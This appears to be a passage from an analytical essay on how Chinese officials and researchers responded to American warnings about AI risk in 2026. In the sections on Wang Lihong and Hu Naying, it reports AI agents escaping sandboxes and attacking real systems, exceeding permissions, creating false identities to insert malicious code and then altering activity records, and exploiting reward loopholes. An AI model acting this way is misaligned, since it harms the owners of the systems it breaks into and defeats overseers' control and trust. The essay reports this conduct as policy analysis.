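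Trump's answer helps explain why Amodei combined a slowdown with chip controls. Any American politician would ask what would stop China from overtaking an American industry that had slowed down, and the controls were Amodei's solution. But they also made the proposal almost impossible for Beijing to accept, because it looked like an offer to make China's second place permanent in the name of safety.

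### Why the messenger mattered

People reasonably discount a warning from someone who would gain from being believed. Anthropic had refused Chinese requests for access to Mythos, accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models and named China among the states behind cyberattacks. Now it was warning of a danger and proposing a remedy that would hurt China.

Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet may have made that risk harder to discuss in China for a while, even among people who already believed in it. An official in Beijing could in principle accept the warning and reject the case for restricting Nvidia's chip sales, since the two are separate questions, but this is hard to do in public. Chinese scientists who repeated the warning that week would have had to explain why they agreed with a man who wanted to cut their laboratories off from chips.

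On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. Yicai's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese business newspaper, pointed this out a day later. The releases would hardly have reassured readers who already suspected that the calls to slow down were a trick. The companies weren't necessarily being hypocritical, because a company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, since its competitors would take its customers. The editorial was fairly measured and treated how to avoid losing control of AI as an open question.

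*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo in The Straits Times, gives another reason for Chinese scepticism, which is confidence in the power of the state. On this view, Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. The Chinese state has more practice at such measures than most governments. But it could not shut down an agent running on servers in another country, or recall every copy of a model whose weights a Chinese company had published.

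The report also suggests that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature and lacks the West's apocalyptic tradition. This seems a weaker explanation, because it doesn't account for Huang, Yao or the drafters at TC260. Self-interest and distrust explain more, since Beijing had rejected American arguments for chip controls long before anyone linked the controls to a slowdown.

### Two official lists of dangers

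The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September, a day after Amodei's and too soon for a minister to have written it in reply. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau had described the main risks of AI at a press conference. The table gives both officials' lists of risks in their original order. Wang's list comes from Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), and Chen's from *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site JRJ.

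| | Wang Lihong, CAC, 1 September | Chen Yixin, State Security, 13 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opaque and unreliable algorithms | Threats to political security from deepfakes and propaganda |
| 2 | Sudden gains in ability, including "extreme" loss of control | Automated hacking |
| 3 | Agents with wide powers over a user's computer | Spying and leaks of secrets |
| 4 | Misuse, from illegal content to dangerous biology, and lost jobs | Foreign monopolies on technology |
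| 5 | Foreign "technological hegemony" | Biased algorithms and outdated laws |
| 6 | | AI in warfare |

Chen put political risks first. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces could use the technology to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening the political system and its ideology. In his section on hacking, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks in automating attacks. This is direct evidence that American models had changed how the head of China's main intelligence service described the threat.

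Chen's six risks do not include AI escaping human control, and Thorbecke notes that he doesn't mention human extinction. The French journal *Le Grand Continent*, which translated the essay in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), concludes that the party worries most about losing political control. That is probably true of Chen's ministry. But his job is to catch spies and protect the party, so his list would have looked much the same whatever other leaders feared. The CAC, which has a reputation for caring only about forbidden content, put loss of control over AI second on its own list and illegal content fourth.

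Chen did not want to slow AI down. In Cowhig's (2026) translation of the essay, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls for the country to mobilise its resources for AI, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. He also wanted a system for preventing and controlling AI risks soon, and China Daily emphasised the call for this system in its headline, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

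### Evidence that Beijing could accept

Wang Lihong's remarks came before Amodei's essay and also drew on American sources. Wang told reporters that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents of their models getting out of control. During safety tests, agents had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and attacked real systems. Wang concluded that the extreme risk of losing control of AI called for great vigilance.

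Wang trusted other American evidence far less. Under the heading of technological hegemony, Wang accused certain countries of fabricating test reports to smear foreign models. Wang named no country or report, but American government testers had published critical assessments of DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The CAC thus believed American companies' reports of their own models' misbehaviour, but rejected foreign reports on other countries' models. This is partly reasonable, because a company has little to gain from admitting that its product broke into someone else's computer, whereas a government has more to gain from finding fault with a rival's product.

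Chinese researchers could also check the companies' reports. On 28 October, a newspaper run by the state news agency published *AI越界警示* (Hu Naying, 2026), which describes tests at CAICT in which researchers tried to reproduce the reported behaviour. Hu helps to run CAICT's safety governance department. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models, which Hu does not name, exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems.

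Hu writes that such incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own. Looking up published test answers does much less harm than breaking into a working system, and some testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users get. But a model can do damage by deceiving people even without a human-like intention to deceive. In one case, a model created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people became suspicious.

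Hu's explanation is mostly about engineering. Hu argues that developers who reward a model for finishing tasks, with little regard for how it does so, teach it to look for loopholes, and that telling a model not to use the internet does not replace disconnecting the machine. Hu wants independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests whenever a developer gives a model more tools or permissions, a system for reporting incidents, and human confirmation before an agent moves money or operates machinery. These proposals go well beyond China's existing rules for chatbots. Hu cites British testing, European law and the American companies' own safety policies as examples of where governance is heading.

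Domestic experience had a similar effect. Early in 2026 Chinese users enthusiastically adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent nicknamed "the lobster" that can control much of a person's computer. Wang and Chen both complained about it. A regulator who had spent the spring worrying about strangers taking over these agents would already have understood, without Amodei's explanation, why an agent with too much power is dangerous. OpenClaw can explain the new attention to agents, but not the sudden interest in recursive self-improvement, because Chinese consumers had not complained about that.

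### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

The two governments kept talking about AI despite the quarrel over Amodei's essay. When Trump visited China in May, they had agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", which Yaqiu Wang counts among the summit's few concrete results. Xi's state visit to the United States went ahead on 24 September, ten days after the foreign ministry's rebuke. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

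A channel requires much less of either side than a slowdown. Neither government has to reveal how capable its best models are or give up a model it plans to build. But the channel could be valuable in the kind of accident Wang and Hu described. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington would want its denial to be believed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had proposed a similar arrangement for this reason, so the idea also had Chinese supporters.

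Deciding what counts as an incident may be difficult. Chinese officials, for whom anquan includes political content, could reasonably want to use the channel to complain about a flood of American-made deepfakes. American officials might think the channel was only for agents that had escaped their tests. Chen's and Wang's lists suggest that Chinese agencies would also disagree with one another about what to include.

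The agreement shows that Beijing, despite its objection to Amodei, was willing to discuss dangerous AI with Americans if the talks were between governments and on equal terms. Amodei had offered neither, since he was a private citizen whose plan aimed to keep China behind.

### The return of the AI law

On 3 November the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site Ifeng reported. The State Council had already included an AI law in its plan for the year's legislation in June 2023, and that August scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote their own draft to influence the drafters of the law. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), DigiChina's translation of the scholars' draft, proposes a national AI office and a list of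 high-risk activities for which developers would need a licence.

The State Council listed the AI law again in 2024 but left it out in 2025, when it promised only to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. Regulators had found they could deal with algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots through separate rules, which were quicker to write and easier to change. The economy was weak, and DeepSeek had just shown what a lightly regulated start-up could do. The legislature instead added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

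Safety concerns probably contributed to the law's return, but there is little evidence of foreign influence. The NDRC spoke seven weeks after Amodei's essay and six days after Hu's article. However, its phrase about the whole life cycle closely matches the wording of the March 2026 five-year plan, which the legislature passed before Anthropic announced Mythos. The NDRC also has economic reasons to want a single law, because companies must now follow rules from several agencies. The American incidents may have made the work more urgent without being the reason it started.

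It matters that the NDRC made the promise, because the agency usually looks after growth and its support removes one likely source of resistance. But the NDRC can't pass a law itself. The ministries will first have to agree on who would enforce the law, and the legislature normally reads a bill three times. The largest gap in the existing rules is that they don't cover models a laboratory keeps for itself. A law that covered models before release would close that gap, but one that only combined the existing rules would not.

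### One sentence in *Qiushi*

The strongest official language on catastrophic risk came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's leading theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) asks how the world should deal with the practical problems of governing AI. Qing Yuan may be a pen name, which party journals often use.

Qing first warns of dangers that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders less time to think. Qing then describes an "even more alarming" danger. Frontier models, Qing writes, already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect. It might even threaten human survival.

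All of this is a single sentence in the Chinese text, and it contains most of the Western argument about catastrophic risk. In an "intelligence explosion", AI that can improve AI speeds up its own progress until it far surpasses people. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Western safety researchers have discussed it for decades. The diverging goals Qing describes are what these researchers call misalignment. Qing seems to have borrowed the whole chain of reasoning. The remark about models breaking away from constraints also resembles what Wang said in September about the American companies' incidents.

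The rest of the essay is more familiar. Citing the World Bank, Qing complains that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Qing also complains that "certain countries" use export controls and small clubs to divide the world. The essay then repeats the four points of Xi's July speech and calls for cooperation through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

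Qing's essay describes a dangerous gap between fast technology and slow governance, which is close to Amodei's diagnosis, but it calls for faster governance rather than slower AI development. It proposes open-source tools for detecting risks, continuous monitoring and quicker emergency responses. Qing argues that governments should draw red lines, keep AI under human control, leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and let AI deliver its full value to the economy.

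Qing's essay recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because they distrust one another. That is sensible diplomacy, but it would delay cooperation on the risk Qing considers most alarming. If an intelligence explosion is a real possibility and models are already escaping their constraints, there may not be time to build trust on easier subjects first.

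### Three ways to read it

Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It may have been a sign that policy was shifting. Some support for that reading comes from the preceding eleven weeks, when the CAC warned of extreme loss of control, TC260 wrote about self-improving AI, CAICT reproduced the incidents and the NDRC promised a law. A year earlier, a state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

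The *Qiushi* passage probably doesn't state the leadership's settled view, but it does show that party writers could now make a claim about threats to human survival. The Central Committee publishes the journal, and its editors are unlikely to print such a claim if they think the leadership would find it absurd or embarrassing. Still, the claim is one sentence in an essay that binds nobody and that no leader signed. Chen, who leads a ministry, had left the subject out of his list two months earlier.

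The essay as a whole reads most naturally as a case for global governance with China in a leading role. It argues that danger crosses borders, that no country can handle it alone, that American blocs make cooperation harder, and that China has founded an organisation open to the developing world. A threat to all of humanity helps this argument because it makes refusing to cooperate look reckless. The timing also fits this reading. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, and a common danger gave Chinese officials a good reason to keep talking to a government that was threatening their companies with sanctions.

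This reading explains why the warning was useful to Qing, but not why it had become believable. Qing could have argued for global governance by citing only deepfakes and power cuts, as Chinese officials had done for years. The American companies' disclosures, and the Chinese tests that followed, had probably made the stronger claim respectable by November. Qing could also have believed the warning while using it to promote an organisation in Shanghai, much as Amodei believed in a danger and used it to argue for chip controls.

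The AI law will be better evidence of the leadership's views than another essay. If the draft requires independent tests before release, or covers models that companies keep for their own use, Chinese officials will have accepted somewhat slower growth to reduce the risks that Qing described.
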